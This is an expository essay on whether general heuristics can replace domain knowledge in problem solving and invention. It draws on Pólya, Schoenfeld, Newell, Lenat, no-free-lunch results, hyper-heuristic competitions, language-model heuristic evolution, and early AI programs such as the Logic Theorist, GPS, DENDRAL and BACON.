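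Goldberg's result only partly answers Polanyi and Dreyfus. Somebody had already reduced each patient to 11 numbers, so the formulas didn't have to select the relevant information. Choosing between two diagnoses is also much easier than proposing a new device. But the result shows that a program can sometimes capture an expert's judgement from examples, without any description of how the expert thinks. A general fitting procedure found weights specific to the task, which is the division of labour that the weak reading proposes. Language models apply the same idea on a far larger scale, learning from text on almost every subject.

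### Pólya's heuristics in the classroom

A short list of general strategies might give a learner most of an expert's skill, even if experts know too many patterns to write down. Mathematics teachers have tested this idea for decades. In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Pólya recommended strategies such as using an analogy, working backwards and solving an easier related problem first.

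Mathematicians recognised their own habits in Pólya's book, but students had trouble applying its advice. Schoenfeld cites studies from 1967 and 1973 in which students learned supposedly general heuristics but failed to transfer them to new areas. Artificial intelligence researchers also made little use of the strategies. Allen Newell described their attitude as "Polya revered and Polya ignored", because they admired his ideas but found them too informal to build on.

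Schoenfeld argued that Pólya's descriptions let people recognise a strategy when they see it, but don't give enough detail for a newcomer to carry it out. For example, Schoenfeld (2013) writes in *Reflections on Problem Solving Theory and Practice* that there are at least a dozen ways to create an easier related problem, and that each is a strategy in itself.

For example, suppose a student has to prove that, for any positive numbers p, q, r and s,

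(p² + 1)(q² + 1)(r² + 1)(s² + 1) / pqrs ≥ 16.

"Solve an easier related problem" doesn't specify which problem to choose. The student could set all four numbers to 1, which gives exactly 16 but proves nothing about other values. Restricting the problem to whole numbers doesn't help much either. Reducing the number of variables does work. The left side is a product of four factors of the same form, so the student can try to show that just one of them, (x² + 1)/x, is at least 2. Since (x − 1)² is never negative, x² + 1 ≥ 2x, and dividing by x gives the result. Each factor is therefore at least 2, and their product is at least 2⁴ = 16.

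Schoenfeld makes the same point about "examine special cases", using three problems that each need a different kind of special case:

- *Find a formula for 1/2! + 2/3! + … + n/(n + 1)!* (Here 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.) It helps to try n = 1, 2 and 3. The sums are 1/2, 5/6 and 23/24, which suggests 1 − 1/(n + 1)!.
- *How do the roots of a polynomial change if its coefficients are put in reverse order?* It helps to pick polynomials that factorise easily. The roots of x² − 5x + 6 are 2 and 3, and those of 6x² − 5x + 1 are 1/2 and 1/3, so the new roots seem to be the reciprocals of the old ones.
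- *If each term of a sequence is the average of the previous two, where does the sequence settle?* It helps to start with 0 and 1. The sequence continues 1/2, 3/4, 5/8, 11/16 and approaches 2/3, which suggests a point two-thirds of the way from the first number to the second.

The rules Schoenfeld draws from these problems refer to whole-number parameters, roots of polynomials and sequences in which each term depends on earlier ones. In Lenat's terms, he has given a vague heuristic several heavily mathematical if-parts. The list is longer than Pólya's but still manageable. Seven strategies with a dozen versions each would make 84 rules, far fewer than a chess master's 50,000 patterns.

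### Knowing a strategy and using it

Students can learn some of these more specific rules. Schoenfeld (1979), in *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance*, gave seven science and mathematics students the same 20 practice problems and solutions over two weeks. Four also received a list of five strategies and notes showing where each solution used one. On a five-problem test, these four solved an average of 2.25 more problems after the training than before, while the other three showed no average gain. Three of the four proved the inequality above. None of the others completed a proof, though one came close.

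The sample was very small, and the design favoured the trained students. They had the list during the final test, and the experimenter reminded them every five minutes to look at it. Even so, one of them worked through messy algebra until the first reminder, then consulted the list and soon solved the problem. Schoenfeld concluded that students must learn when to use a strategy as well as how. This supports the second premise of the argument against general heuristics, that success depends on selecting them well.

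The untrained students' results bear on the middle reading, that general methods can turn experience into domain-specific heuristics. These students had seen four problems solved by looking for a pattern at n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, but none of them tried this on a similar test problem. They could later quote some of the practice problems almost word for word, so they hadn't forgotten the examples. One student worked out the fewer-variables strategy for herself. Twenty problems is not much experience, but the result suggests that remembering examples doesn't reliably lead people to extract a useful rule from them.

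Schoenfeld reports that his later university courses made students much better at solving unfamiliar problems. In 1985 he listed heuristics separately from a person's mathematical knowledge, but by 2010 he counted them as part of it.

### How much transfers to new problems?

John Sweller, Richard Clark and Paul Kirschner argued in 2010 that teaching general problem-solving skills is no substitute for teaching mathematics. In their view, experts do well because they remember many types of problem and how to solve them, much as chess masters remember positions. They saw no good experimental evidence that general strategies help with problems unlike those in the lessons, and they recommended that learners study worked examples instead. Schoenfeld's experiment doesn't refute them, because he deliberately chose test problems that resembled the practice problems. Gobet and Simon report that most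 studies have found chess players to be no better than other people at mental tasks unrelated to chess, which also supports their view.

Their case is harder to apply to invention. In *Problem solving in the mathematics curriculum*, Foster (2023) explains that a common definition counts a task as a problem only for someone who has no ready method of solving it, and as an exercise for anyone else. Worked examples help by turning problems into exercises, but nobody can study a worked example of a device that doesn't exist yet. An inventor can study examples of the parts, but must find another way to work out the rest.

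David Perkins, one of the psychologists behind the join heuristic, took a middle position with Gavriel Salomon in 1989. They accepted that general strategies achieve little without knowledge of the field, and compared them to hands, which can grip many things but need something to grip. They also thought that a skill can transfer if learners practise it in varied situations until it becomes automatic, or if they deliberately look for the principle behind a solution and for other places to use it. In their view, many of the experiments that failed to show transfer met neither condition.

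The former AI researcher behind Meaningness gives an example of successful transfer from his own work. Dozens of researchers had written complicated programs for planning a robot's actions that didn't always work. He spent a year on the problem and found a simple method that he could prove always worked. The problem became easy once he restated it in mathematical logic, which he happened to have studied and the others probably hadn't. He puts this down mostly to luck, and advises people to learn as many kinds of mathematics as possible because it is hard to predict which will be useful.

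A program could follow that advice more thoroughly than any student and would always consult its list of strategies. But trying every strategy on every problem takes time, so the longer the list, the more important it is to have a good way to choose what to try first.

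## Why might a more general heuristic be a weaker one?

A program that used one strategy for everything would not have to choose from a long list, but Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence research, argued in 1969 that such a strategy would be weak. In his chapter *Heuristic Programming: Ill-Structured Problems* (reprinted as an appendix to NASA's *Machine Intelligence and Robotics*, 1980), he proposed that methods become less powerful as they become more general. Bennett and Dietterich, in *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, explain generality as the range of problems a method applies to, and power as its efficiency in solving them.

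### Newell's trade-off

Newell reasoned that every condition a method places on its problems narrows the range of problems it can solve, but also gives it more information to use. Suppose someone has to find a name in a list of a million. If the names are in no particular order, they have to check them one by one, which could take a million steps. If the names are in alphabetical order, they can open the list in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat, which takes about 20 steps.

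Searching a list by halving requires the list to be in order. That is a condition on the problem rather than knowledge of a field, so the method works equally well on telephone directories and star catalogues. Even if Newell is right, then, powerful methods need assumptions but not necessarily domain knowledge. Some of these assumptions hold in many fields, but somebody has to know whether they hold in the case at hand.

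Bennett and Dietterich describe how a program changes as it becomes less general. A simple generate-and-test program for solving x + 3 = 10 would try whole numbers and substitute each into the equation. A more specialized program subtracts 3 from both sides and generates only 7, which it doesn't need to test. The first program can also solve x² + 3x = 10 if someone changes the test, but the second works only for the original equation. Bennett and Dietterich describe the change from the first program to the second as moving knowledge from the test into the generator. They derived several weak methods from generate-and-test mostly in this way, although some derivations needed other changes too. A program for designing paper clips can likewise apply the flatness rule in either the test or the generator.

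According to Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Newell thought of ill-structured problems as those for which only weak methods are available. Simon's example is an architect designing a house without a standard plan. The architect starts with no definite test for a good house and no complete list of possible materials, which might include ice or camel hide. Simon doubted that there was a sharp boundary between ill-structured and well-structured problems, since nearly all problems are ill structured until someone prepares them for a problem solver. The person who prepares them supplies many of the conditions that a powerful method can exploit.

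A program can also gain power by doing more computation. *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (Newell, 1983), a personal history by an admitted partisan, attributes the power of 1970s expert systems to large amounts of domain-specific knowledge. But the successful chess programs of the same period relied on good engineering and a great deal of search, examining a million positions per move. A faster computer makes a general method more powerful without making it less general, so the trade-off between generality and power is clearest when the amount of computation is fixed.

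### Where a heuristic helps and where it harms

Lenat, who calls heuristics "compiled hindsight", tried to explain why they work. He imagined a function that gives the appropriateness of any action in any situation, and assumed that it varies smoothly with both and doesn't change over time. If an action worked in one situation, it should work in similar ones, and similar actions should work too. A rule that would have helped in the past is therefore worth remembering.

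On this theory, each heuristic has a range of situations where it helps. Lenat's main example is the advice to draw a diagram when guessing whether a mathematical conjecture is true. This works very well in plane geometry, but it often misleads people in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. For example, any curve a person draws will seem to confirm that every unbroken curve has a definite slope somewhere, yet Karl Weierstrass published a counterexample in the nineteenth century. Lenat recommends checking such conjectures against a book of known counterexamples instead.

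A heuristic tends to do the most damage just outside its range, where it still seems to apply. Catching falling objects is usually sensible, but people burn themselves every year by catching falling irons. Far outside its range, a heuristic does no harm because nobody would think of using it.

Lenat pictured this as a graph with situations along the horizontal axis and a heuristic's usefulness on the vertical axis. He considered two ways of making a rule more specific:

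- *Specialise the action.* "Generalise a test" could become "generalise a test by dropping one of its conditions". The new rule gives more guidance but works only for tests that have several conditions. Its curve is taller and narrower than the old one, and the area underneath stays roughly the same. This is Lenat's version of the trade-off.
- *Specialise the if-part.* "Draw a diagram" could become "if the conjecture is in geometry, draw a diagram". The peak is no higher, but the rule no longer does harm in real analysis.

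The change to the if-part matters more for the argument against general heuristics. "Draw a diagram" is already a good rule, but it lacks information about when to use it. That information can be very short, though someone has to know that geometry and analysis differ in this respect.

Lenat didn't take the constant area literally. He called the graphs metaphors and admitted that nobody had a procedure for plotting them. He listed the claim that there is always a trade-off, along with Newtonian mechanics, as an example of a conjecture that is false but still useful as a heuristic. A rule can easily become narrower without becoming better. For example, "smack a noisy projector" is no more effective than "smack a device that is acting up".

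Lenat, Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Woody Bledsoe arranged the 243 heuristics from Lenat's mathematics program AM into a tree, with general rules above their more specific versions. Most of the general rules were no less powerful than the rules below them. They replaced the tree, which was twelve levels deep, with an equivalent one that had four levels and fewer than fifty rules.

A small experiment with AM also favoured the more general of two rules. After AM had been running for some time, it produced 29 useful concepts and 271 poor ones. Lenat then tried adding a rule by hand:

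| Rule added | Useful concepts | Poor concepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 271 |
| Avoid conjectures that link prime numbers with addition | 29 | 260 |
| Prefer conjectures that link a concept with the operations used to define it | 27 | 220 |

The general rule removed 51 poor concepts but also two useful ones, while the specific rule removed only 11 poor concepts. The specific rule is safer when it applies, but it applies much less often. This single comparison in one program doesn't refute the trade-off between generality and power, but it shows that a rule can be weaker per use and still bring more total benefit.

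Lenat thought this made specialising old heuristics an unpromising way to produce new ones, because most of the results would be no better than the originals. Early experiments led him to favour analogy instead. For example, "look for examples of a concept before trying to prove theorems about it" is good advice in many branches of mathematics. Even where two fields need different rules, people may discover those rules in similar ways, such as by comparing successful proofs with failed ones.

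Some very specific rules were worth keeping. Lenat's example is a rule about which side of a particular model of projector to smack, which could be useful because it reflects where the motor is mounted. The weak methods at the top of the tree also remained, and the rules that were lost were mostly in the middle.

### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a result that people often cite against general methods. Consider a finite set of candidates and a function f that gives each one a score. A search algorithm tests m different candidates, choosing each on the basis of the scores so far. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, and any sequence d of m scores,

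Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sum is over every possible function f. In words, if all functions are equally likely, both algorithms have the same chance of seeing any given sequence of scores. By any measure based on the scores they find, they do equally well on average.

Suppose there are three clips, A, B and C, and each either works or fails, so there are 2³ = 8 possible functions from clips to outcomes. One algorithm tests A and then B. It finds a working clip unless both fail, which happens for two functions, so it succeeds for six of the eight. A second algorithm tests A, then tests B if A worked and C if A failed. It succeeds for all four functions where A works and two of the four where A fails, so it also succeeds for six. No other rule for choosing two clips would do better. With more clips, an algorithm that moved towards worse designs would do as well on average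 as hill climbing.

The theorem depends on the assumption that every function is equally likely. With the 191 million clips from the earlier example, there are 2 to the power of 191 million ways to label each clip as working or failing. Under nearly all of these labellings, a clip's shape has nothing to do with whether it works, so testing one clip doesn't help predict whether similar clips work. With real wire, however, a slightly different bend usually gives a slightly different grip, which is the kind of smoothness Lenat assumed.

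The usual reply to the theorem is therefore that real problems share structure. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley (2001), in *The No Free Lunch and Problem Description Length*, show that the theorem holds for a set of equally likely problems only if shuffling the scores among the candidates always gives another problem in the set. A set of realistic clip problems fails this condition, because shuffling the scores would give problems in which a clip's grip is unrelated to its shape. Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, show that only a tiny fraction of all possible sets of problems meet this condition.

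This reply seems right, and it means one general method can be better than another across all the problems people care about. But it doesn't show that any general method is good enough. Smoothness is a weak assumption, and the airplane inventors who relied on it made little progress because a faulty tail could hide the benefit of a better wing. Wolpert and Macready concluded that designers should build knowledge of the problem into their algorithms. Their theorem supports this advice but can't show how much of that knowledge has to be specific to one field.

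### How much is a good language worth?

Leonid Levin's *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) describes a method that is about as general as possible. It applies to any problem for which a computer can check a proposed answer. The method runs every possible program at once. A program ℓ bits long gets about 2^−ℓ of the computer's time, so each extra bit halves its share. Whenever a program produces an answer, the method checks it and stops if it is correct.

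If some program of length ℓ produces a correct answer in t steps, including the check, the search will finish within about

2^ℓ × t steps.

Levin's method needs no knowledge of the field, and on a given kind of problem no other method is faster by more than a constant factor, however large the problem becomes. But that constant can be very large. If the shortest program that solves a design problem is 50 bits long and takes 1,000 steps, Levin's method could take as many as 2⁵⁰ × 1,000 steps, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁸. A computer that performs a billion steps per second would need up to about 36 years.

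Now suppose we have a programming language designed for the field, with short names for its common parts and operations. If the solution is only 20 bits long in this language and still takes 1,000 steps, the bound falls to 2²⁰ × 1,000 steps, which take about a second. Saving 30 bits reduces the bound by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion.

Fairly modest pieces of knowledge can save this many bits. The flatness rule reduces the number of clips by a factor of 1,024, so describing clips as turns on a flat sheet saves 10 bits. Three independent rules of this strength would give the billionfold improvement. Simon similarly observes that a problem may be hopeless in one problem space but easy in another. For instance, someone struggling to derive a statement in elementary logic could check it with a truth table instead.

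The search can in principle find such a language by itself, because a general programming language can define any other. But if the definition takes 1,000 bits, finding it multiplies the bound by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is more computation than any computer could do. Building the language gradually, by giving short names to whatever worked on easier problems, would take much less computation. This would fit the middle reading, in which a general method produces domain-specific heuristics from experience. If a programmer supplies the language instead, the search is general but much of the domain knowledge is in the representation.

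### Choosing an algorithm for each problem

Instead of looking for one powerful general method, a program could contain many specialised methods and pick one for each problem. The computer scientist John Rice (1976) formalised this in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*. Given a problem x, the program measures some features f(x) and uses a rule S to choose an algorithm from a fixed set. The aim is to find the rule that makes the performance

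p(S(f(x)), x)

as high as possible over the problems the program will meet.

Suppose a program has to sort lists of 1,000 numbers. Insertion sort, which puts each number into place among those before it, makes about 250,000 comparisons if the list is in random order, but only about 1,000 if the list is almost sorted. Merge sort, which sorts small pieces and combines them, never makes more than about 10,000. The program could use the better method each time if it had a rough measure of how disordered each list was. But if getting that measure took more than 10,000 steps, it would be faster to always use merge sort.

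Rice's scheme works well in practice for some problems. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2008) describes a program that chooses among existing solvers that decide whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The program measures features such as the ratio of constraints to variables, and uses them to predict how long each solver would take. It won three gold medals at the field's 2007 competition. Its prediction method could be used in any field, but people who knew which properties make formulas hard chose its features, and other specialists wrote the solvers.

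The third premise of the argument against general heuristics, that choosing a heuristic draws on knowledge of the field, looks correct in this case. Lenat reports that people who look for general rules for choosing a heuristic find few, and that fewer still make much difference. AM tried its most specific relevant heuristic first, and this caused few serious problems. That order can't be right in every case, because some general rules, such as "if a fire breaks out, escape", should take priority whenever they apply.

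### The 2011 Cross-domain Heuristic Search Challenge

A *hyper-heuristic* is a general procedure for choosing among heuristics or generating new ones. The kind that chooses usually starts with a candidate solution, changes it with an operator, and uses the new score to choose what to try next. It learns which operators work from the scores alone, so it may not need the features that Rice's scheme depends on.

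The Cross-domain Heuristic Search Challenge tested this idea in 2011. *HyFlex* (Ochoa, Hyde and colleagues, 2012) describes the competition's software, which kept each entrant's program, a hyper-heuristic, separate from the details of each problem. The program had access to the score of each solution, the number of operators and each operator's broad type, such as "make a random change" or "improve the solution step by step". It had no information about whether it was packing boxes or planning deliveries.

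Entrants could practise on four domains:

- satisfying as many logical constraints as possible
- packing items into as few bins as possible
- ordering jobs on a series of machines
- scheduling staff

The organisers kept two more domains hidden until the competition. One was the travelling salesman problem, which is to find a short tour through a set of cities, and the other was planning routes for delivery vehicles. Each of the six domains had five problems, and programs had ten minutes for each run. The best program on each problem got 10 points and those in second to eighth place got fewer, so the maximum score was 300.

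AdapHH placed first among 20 entrants, with 181 points to the runner-up's 134. Misir, Verbeeck and colleagues (2012) describe it in *An Intelligent Hyper-heuristic Framework for CHeSC 2011*. The program tracked how much each operator improved the solution for the time it took, and temporarily dropped the poor ones. It also learned which pairs of operators worked well in sequence, and sometimes accepted a worse solution to escape a dead end.

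Even AdapHH, the best general procedure, performed unevenly. It scored about 40 of the 50 available points on the hidden travelling salesman problems, but only 16 on vehicle routing and fewer than 10 on staff scheduling, although its designers had been able to practise on staff scheduling. The scoring compared the entrants only with each other, so it can't show how they would have done against a program built for one domain.

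The competition is good evidence that a program can select heuristics well without any information about the field, at least when tests are quick. In ten minutes, a program can apply operators thousands of times and learn from the results. The airplane inventors tested somewhat more than a hundred designs in 110 years, so they couldn't have learned to select heuristics this way.

But the competition gives little support to the strong claim that general heuristics are enough without knowledge of the field, because people had written the operators by hand for each domain. For the travelling salesman problem, a typical operator reverses part of the tour to remove a crossing, which makes no sense for packing boxes. The organisers had also written the code that represents and scores solutions. AdapHH had to discover which of about a dozen sensible operators to use, but it didn't have to invent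 any.

### Letting a language model write the operators

More recently, researchers have used language models to write heuristics that people once wrote by hand. In *Evolution of Heuristics*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) maintain a collection of heuristics, each stored as a short description and code. The language model writes new ones based on those in the collection, and a program tests them on sample problems and keeps the best. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies a similar loop to larger programs.

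Liu and colleagues tell the model to write a heuristic as different as possible from the existing ones, to build on an idea that several of them share, or to modify one, change its numerical settings or simplify it. These instructions are so general that a designer could follow them to improve a chair, yet the resulting heuristics are specific to the problem, such as a formula for deciding which bin should take the next item. Liu and colleagues report that their bin-packing heuristics beat widely used ones designed by people.

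In this system, general heuristics guide the search and the language model provides knowledge of the field. Its training data presumably included a great deal about bin packing, a standard topic in computer science. People still choose the overall framework, define the part of the algorithm that the model has to write and supply the test. The result fits the weak reading better than the strong one, because the general procedure works with knowledge that the model learned from data.

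Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce the model's reliance on its training data. Their system, *ReEvo*, prompts a language model to compare a better heuristic with a worse one and write a hint about the difference. The model then uses the accumulated hints in later attempts. These hints resemble Lenat's compiled hindsight. In some experiments they also removed the problem description, leaving the model only unlabelled inputs and scores, and they report competitive results. If the model really didn't recognise the problems, its hints would be new domain-specific heuristics, as the middle reading requires. But a table of distances between points is fairly easy to recognise without a label, and the test problems were well known.

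## What did the first general problem-solving programs achieve?

The problem-solving programs of the 1950s to the 1980s had no large body of text to learn from, so nearly everything they knew about a field came from their programmers. This makes them useful evidence, because one can list what the programmers put in and ask how much it contributed to the results. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote several of the best known. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, they proposed that intelligent systems solve problems by heuristic search.

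### The Logic Theorist

Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw created the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. Its task was to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program works backwards from the theorem, using three methods:

- Substitution looks for an axiom or an earlier theorem that becomes the goal when the program replaces its variables.
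- Detachment looks for a known statement "p implies q" when the goal is q, and then tries to prove p.
- Chaining looks for a known statement "p implies q" when the goal is "p implies r", and then tries to prove "q implies r". It can also start from the other end.

For example, one early theorem is that a statement is false if it implies its own negation, written (p → ¬p) → ¬p. The program has the axiom (p ∨ p) → p, where ∨ means "or". Replacing p with ¬p gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. *Principia* defines a → b as ¬a ∨ b, so ¬p ∨ ¬p is another way of writing p → ¬p, and the proof is complete.

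Newell, Shaw and Simon tested the program on the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia*, and it proved 38 of them. They described the results in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957). For a later theorem, 2.85, the program found a shorter proof than the one in the book, and Russell was delighted when Simon showed it to him.

*Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) reports a recent rerun of the original code. The 1956 version, which Simon's family and students had first acted out by hand, proved 40 of the 52 theorems. A teaching version from 1963 proved 33, plus two in doubtful ways. The difference between the original 38 and the new 40 means little, because Moews had to repair the 1956 code, including a routine that kept substituting an expression into itself forever, and because the 1957 paper doesn't seem to state how much time and memory the program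 had. But the rerun makes the original claim easier to believe.

The order of theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* helped the Logic Theorist a good deal. When the program attempted a theorem, it could use all the earlier ones, including any it had failed to prove. The book builds up its results gradually, so a useful intermediate result was often already available.

The Logic Theorist's methods also weren't enough to prove some theorems, such as p ∨ ¬¬¬p. A person could start from p ∨ ¬p and replace ¬p with ¬¬¬p, but the original program has no method for replacing one side of an "or" with something that side implies. More searching wouldn't have helped, because the program needed another operator. According to Moews and Shrager, the 1963 version prints a proof only because of a mistake in its chaining rule, which happens to give a true result here.

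A few years later, the logician Hao Wang avoided almost all of the search by writing a program based on a different way of setting out proofs in logic. It proved more than 200 theorems from *Principia* in under an hour. Wang's program was far better at this task, but its method was useless outside logic.

### The General Problem Solver

After studying how people prove theorems, Newell, Shaw and Simon added means-ends analysis to their program and then generalised it into the General Problem Solver (GPS). A UT Austin course page describes GPS as an attempt at a general mechanism for tackling unfamiliar fields, provided that someone first supplied it with knowledge of the field.

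*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a short run goal by goal. GPS has to turn R · (¬P → Q) into (Q ∨ P) · R, where the dot means "and". It has a table that links each kind of difference to the rules that might remove it. These are the entries it needs:

| Difference | Rules to try |
|---|---|
| Parts in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of an "and" or an "or" |
| Wrong connective | Change A ∨ B to ¬(¬A · ¬B), or the reverse |
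| | Change A → B to ¬A ∨ B, or the reverse |

GPS then proceeds as follows:

1. R comes first in the starting expression but last in the goal. The table suggests swapping, which gives (¬P → Q) · R.
2. The right-hand sides now match, but the left-hand sides are ¬P → Q and Q ∨ P, which have different connectives. GPS tries the first rule for this difference. The rule needs an "or" to work on, so GPS creates the subgoal of getting one. This is no easier than the goal it already had, so it drops the rule.
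3. It tries the other rule, which turns ¬P → Q into P ∨ Q.
4. Only the order is still wrong. Swapping gives (Q ∨ P) · R, and the problem is solved.

GPS used the same general procedures on every task, comparing expressions, creating subgoals and dropping unproductive ones. But people wrote the rules, the list of differences, the ranking of those differences by difficulty and the table. A programmer had to supply all of this again for each new kind of task.

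The programmer's ranking of differences can contain a large part of the solution. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. If the programmer ranks the largest disc as the most serious difference, means-ends analysis solves the puzzle without a wrong move. If the smallest disc ranks highest, the program starts by putting it on the final peg, where it blocks all the others.

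Ernst and Newell (1969) describe a version of GPS that worked on eleven kinds of task, including the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, water-jug problems, letter series, sentence parsing and simple integrals. This breadth was impressive for the 1960s, but the problems were small, and specialised programs could do much more. James Slagle's SAINT, an integration program from 1961, had solved 84 of 86 problems, most of them from MIT calculus examinations.

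Another of the eleven tasks was to find a walk through Königsberg that crosses each of its seven bridges exactly once. No such walk exists, so GPS could only search and fail. Leonhard Euler had proved this in 1736 by counting the bridges at each piece of land. Passing through a piece of land uses two of its bridges, so only the places where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg, all four pieces of land have an odd number. Euler's proof depends on considering counts of bridges instead of routes, and GPS had no means of changing the representation it was given.

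*Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967) identified two conflicting demands on a general program's language. It must be flexible enough to state many kinds of problem, but simple enough for the program's methods to find differences and apply operators. Each new task therefore tended to require more work on the language, even though the search method stayed the same.

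A program could compute some of the missing knowledge. In 1970, Eavarone and Ernst described one that found good rankings and tables for GPS by examining the operators. This supports the middle reading, although people still had to write the operators.

According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell increasingly worked on overcoming the "limitations and inflexibilities" of these early programs, and this work led to a system called Soar. *The Problems with Problem Solving* (2012) calls his and Simon's approach a major breakthrough but argues that its conceptual and methodological difficulties eventually brought problem-solving research to an impasse.

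### DENDRAL and the knowledge principle

Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, took a different approach at Stanford in the mid-1960s. With the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, the chemist Carl Djerassi and the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan, he developed DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of unknown molecules. It relies mainly on data from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into pieces and records the pieces' weights.

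Lederberg devised a procedure that generates every structure for a given chemical formula exactly once. It follows the limits on how many bonds each kind of atom can form, which excludes most ways of connecting the atoms. But the number of structures still grows very quickly with the number of atoms. The formula C₂₀H₄₃N has 14,715,813 structures, even without counting different arrangements in space.

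DENDRAL therefore used knowledge of chemistry to decide what to generate. One of its rules was for recognising ketones, molecules in which a carbon atom with a double bond to oxygen sits between two other carbon groups. The carbon and oxygen together weigh 28 units. A ketone often breaks on one side of this pair or the other, and the pair can stay with either neighbour. If the two resulting pieces weigh x₁ and x₂, their sum counts the pair twice, so for a molecule of mass M

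x₁ + x₂ = M + 28.

The rule also checks for peaks at x₁ − 28 and x₂ − 28, the masses of the neighbouring groups on their own.

Suppose the formula is C₆H₁₂O, which has a mass of 100, and the instrument shows strong peaks at 57 and 71. These add up to 128, as the rule requires. Subtracting 28 from each gives 29 and 43, the masses of groups with two and three carbon atoms. Only two ketones have this combination, because the three carbons can form either a straight or a branched group. DENDRAL can start with the ketone pattern without generating the alcohols, ethers and other compounds with the same formula.

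DENDRAL's overall method, generate-and-test preceded by a planning stage, is general, but the ketone rule is useful only in chemistry. By 1970 DENDRAL interpreted the spectra of some families of molecules about as well as a chemist with a doctorate, and Djerassi's group used it in their own research.

Feigenbaum concluded that a program's power comes mainly from its knowledge of its field, and secondarily from its reasoning method. He and Douglas Lenat developed this into the *knowledge principle* in "On the Thresholds of Knowledge", which they presented in 1987 and later expanded. They suggested that a program needs some knowledge before it can state a task properly, and more before it can do the task competently. Beyond a further threshold, extra knowledge is rarely useful. They thought more search could make up for some missing knowledge, but not for much in a hard field.

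DENDRAL is good evidence for this principle in fields where experts already know a lot. It is weaker evidence about invention, because there may be no expert like Djerassi to consult on the newest part of a device. Lenat and Feigenbaum also thought that specific knowledge would often run out, and they argued that in unfamiliar situations a program should fall back on more general knowledge or look for analogies in distant fields. Lenat's response was Cyc, a project to write down a vast amount of common sense by hand, so he too did not think a few general heuristics would be enough.

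The DENDRAL team also tried to automate the collecting of rules. Their program Meta-DENDRAL started with known molecules and their spectra and looked for rules about which bonds break. It found new rules for a family of steroids, and the team published them in a chemistry journal. This fits the middle reading quite well. But chemists had specified the terms the program could use to express a rule and had told it which kinds of break were plausible.

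### BACON and Kepler's third law

The best early case for general heuristics is BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley began in the 1970s and developed with Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow. BACON looks for laws in tables of numbers. Its central heuristics contain no physics:

- If a quantity has the same value in every case, propose that it is constant.
- If two quantities rise together, consider their ratio.
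- If one quantity rises as another falls, consider their product.

These are enough to find Kepler's third law of planetary motion. In the table below, D is a planet's average distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1, and P is the planet's orbital period in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
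| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.45 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

BACON starts with the columns for each planet's distance from the sun (D) and orbital period (P). D and P rise together, so it calculates D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law states.

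BACON needed only three steps, but the search space was small. If D and P can each have a whole-number power from −3 to 3, there are 48 combinations, excluding the trivial one where both powers are zero. Two of these, D³/P² and its inverse, are constant. A program trying the combinations in random order would find one of the two after about 16 attempts on average. The heuristics shorten the search, but a computer could do it without them.

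The range of BACON's results is more impressive. With much the same heuristics, versions of the program rediscovered Ohm's law for electric currents, Galileo's law of falling bodies and Joseph Black's law for the temperature of mixed liquids. Later versions could also explain their data by introducing a new property, such as a number for each substance that corresponds to its specific heat, without needing a rule written for liquids.

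### Who chose the variables?

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in 1992 that BACON received its data in almost exactly the form it needed. In their view, the hard part of Kepler's work was finding the relevant quantities among a mass of other information. BACON's programmers had done this for it by supplying two columns of numbers.

It is easy to see how much the choice of columns matters. Nobody on Earth directly observes Mars's period of 1.881 years. What astronomers see is that Mars returns to its place opposite the Sun in the sky every 2.135 years. The Earth is moving too, so they have to calculate the true period from

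1/P = 1 − 1/2.135.

This gives P = 1.881. For Jupiter and Saturn, the observed intervals are 1.092 and 1.035 years. If BACON were given these intervals instead of P, its ratios and products would never be constant, because no combination of powers of D and the interval is the same for all three planets. Calculating P already requires the assumption that the Earth goes round the Sun. Epstein argues more generally in *Knowledge Representation in Automated Scientific Discovery* that with the right representation, discovery becomes "nearly effortless".

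Simon and his colleagues had anticipated much of this criticism. They presented BACON as a model of one part of science, finding laws in data, and wrote other programs for other parts. Scientists often work on data that others have collected, as Kepler did with Tycho Brahe's observations. Finding the pattern also isn't trivial for people. In 1990 Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 university students the two columns without saying what the numbers meant, and only four found the law.

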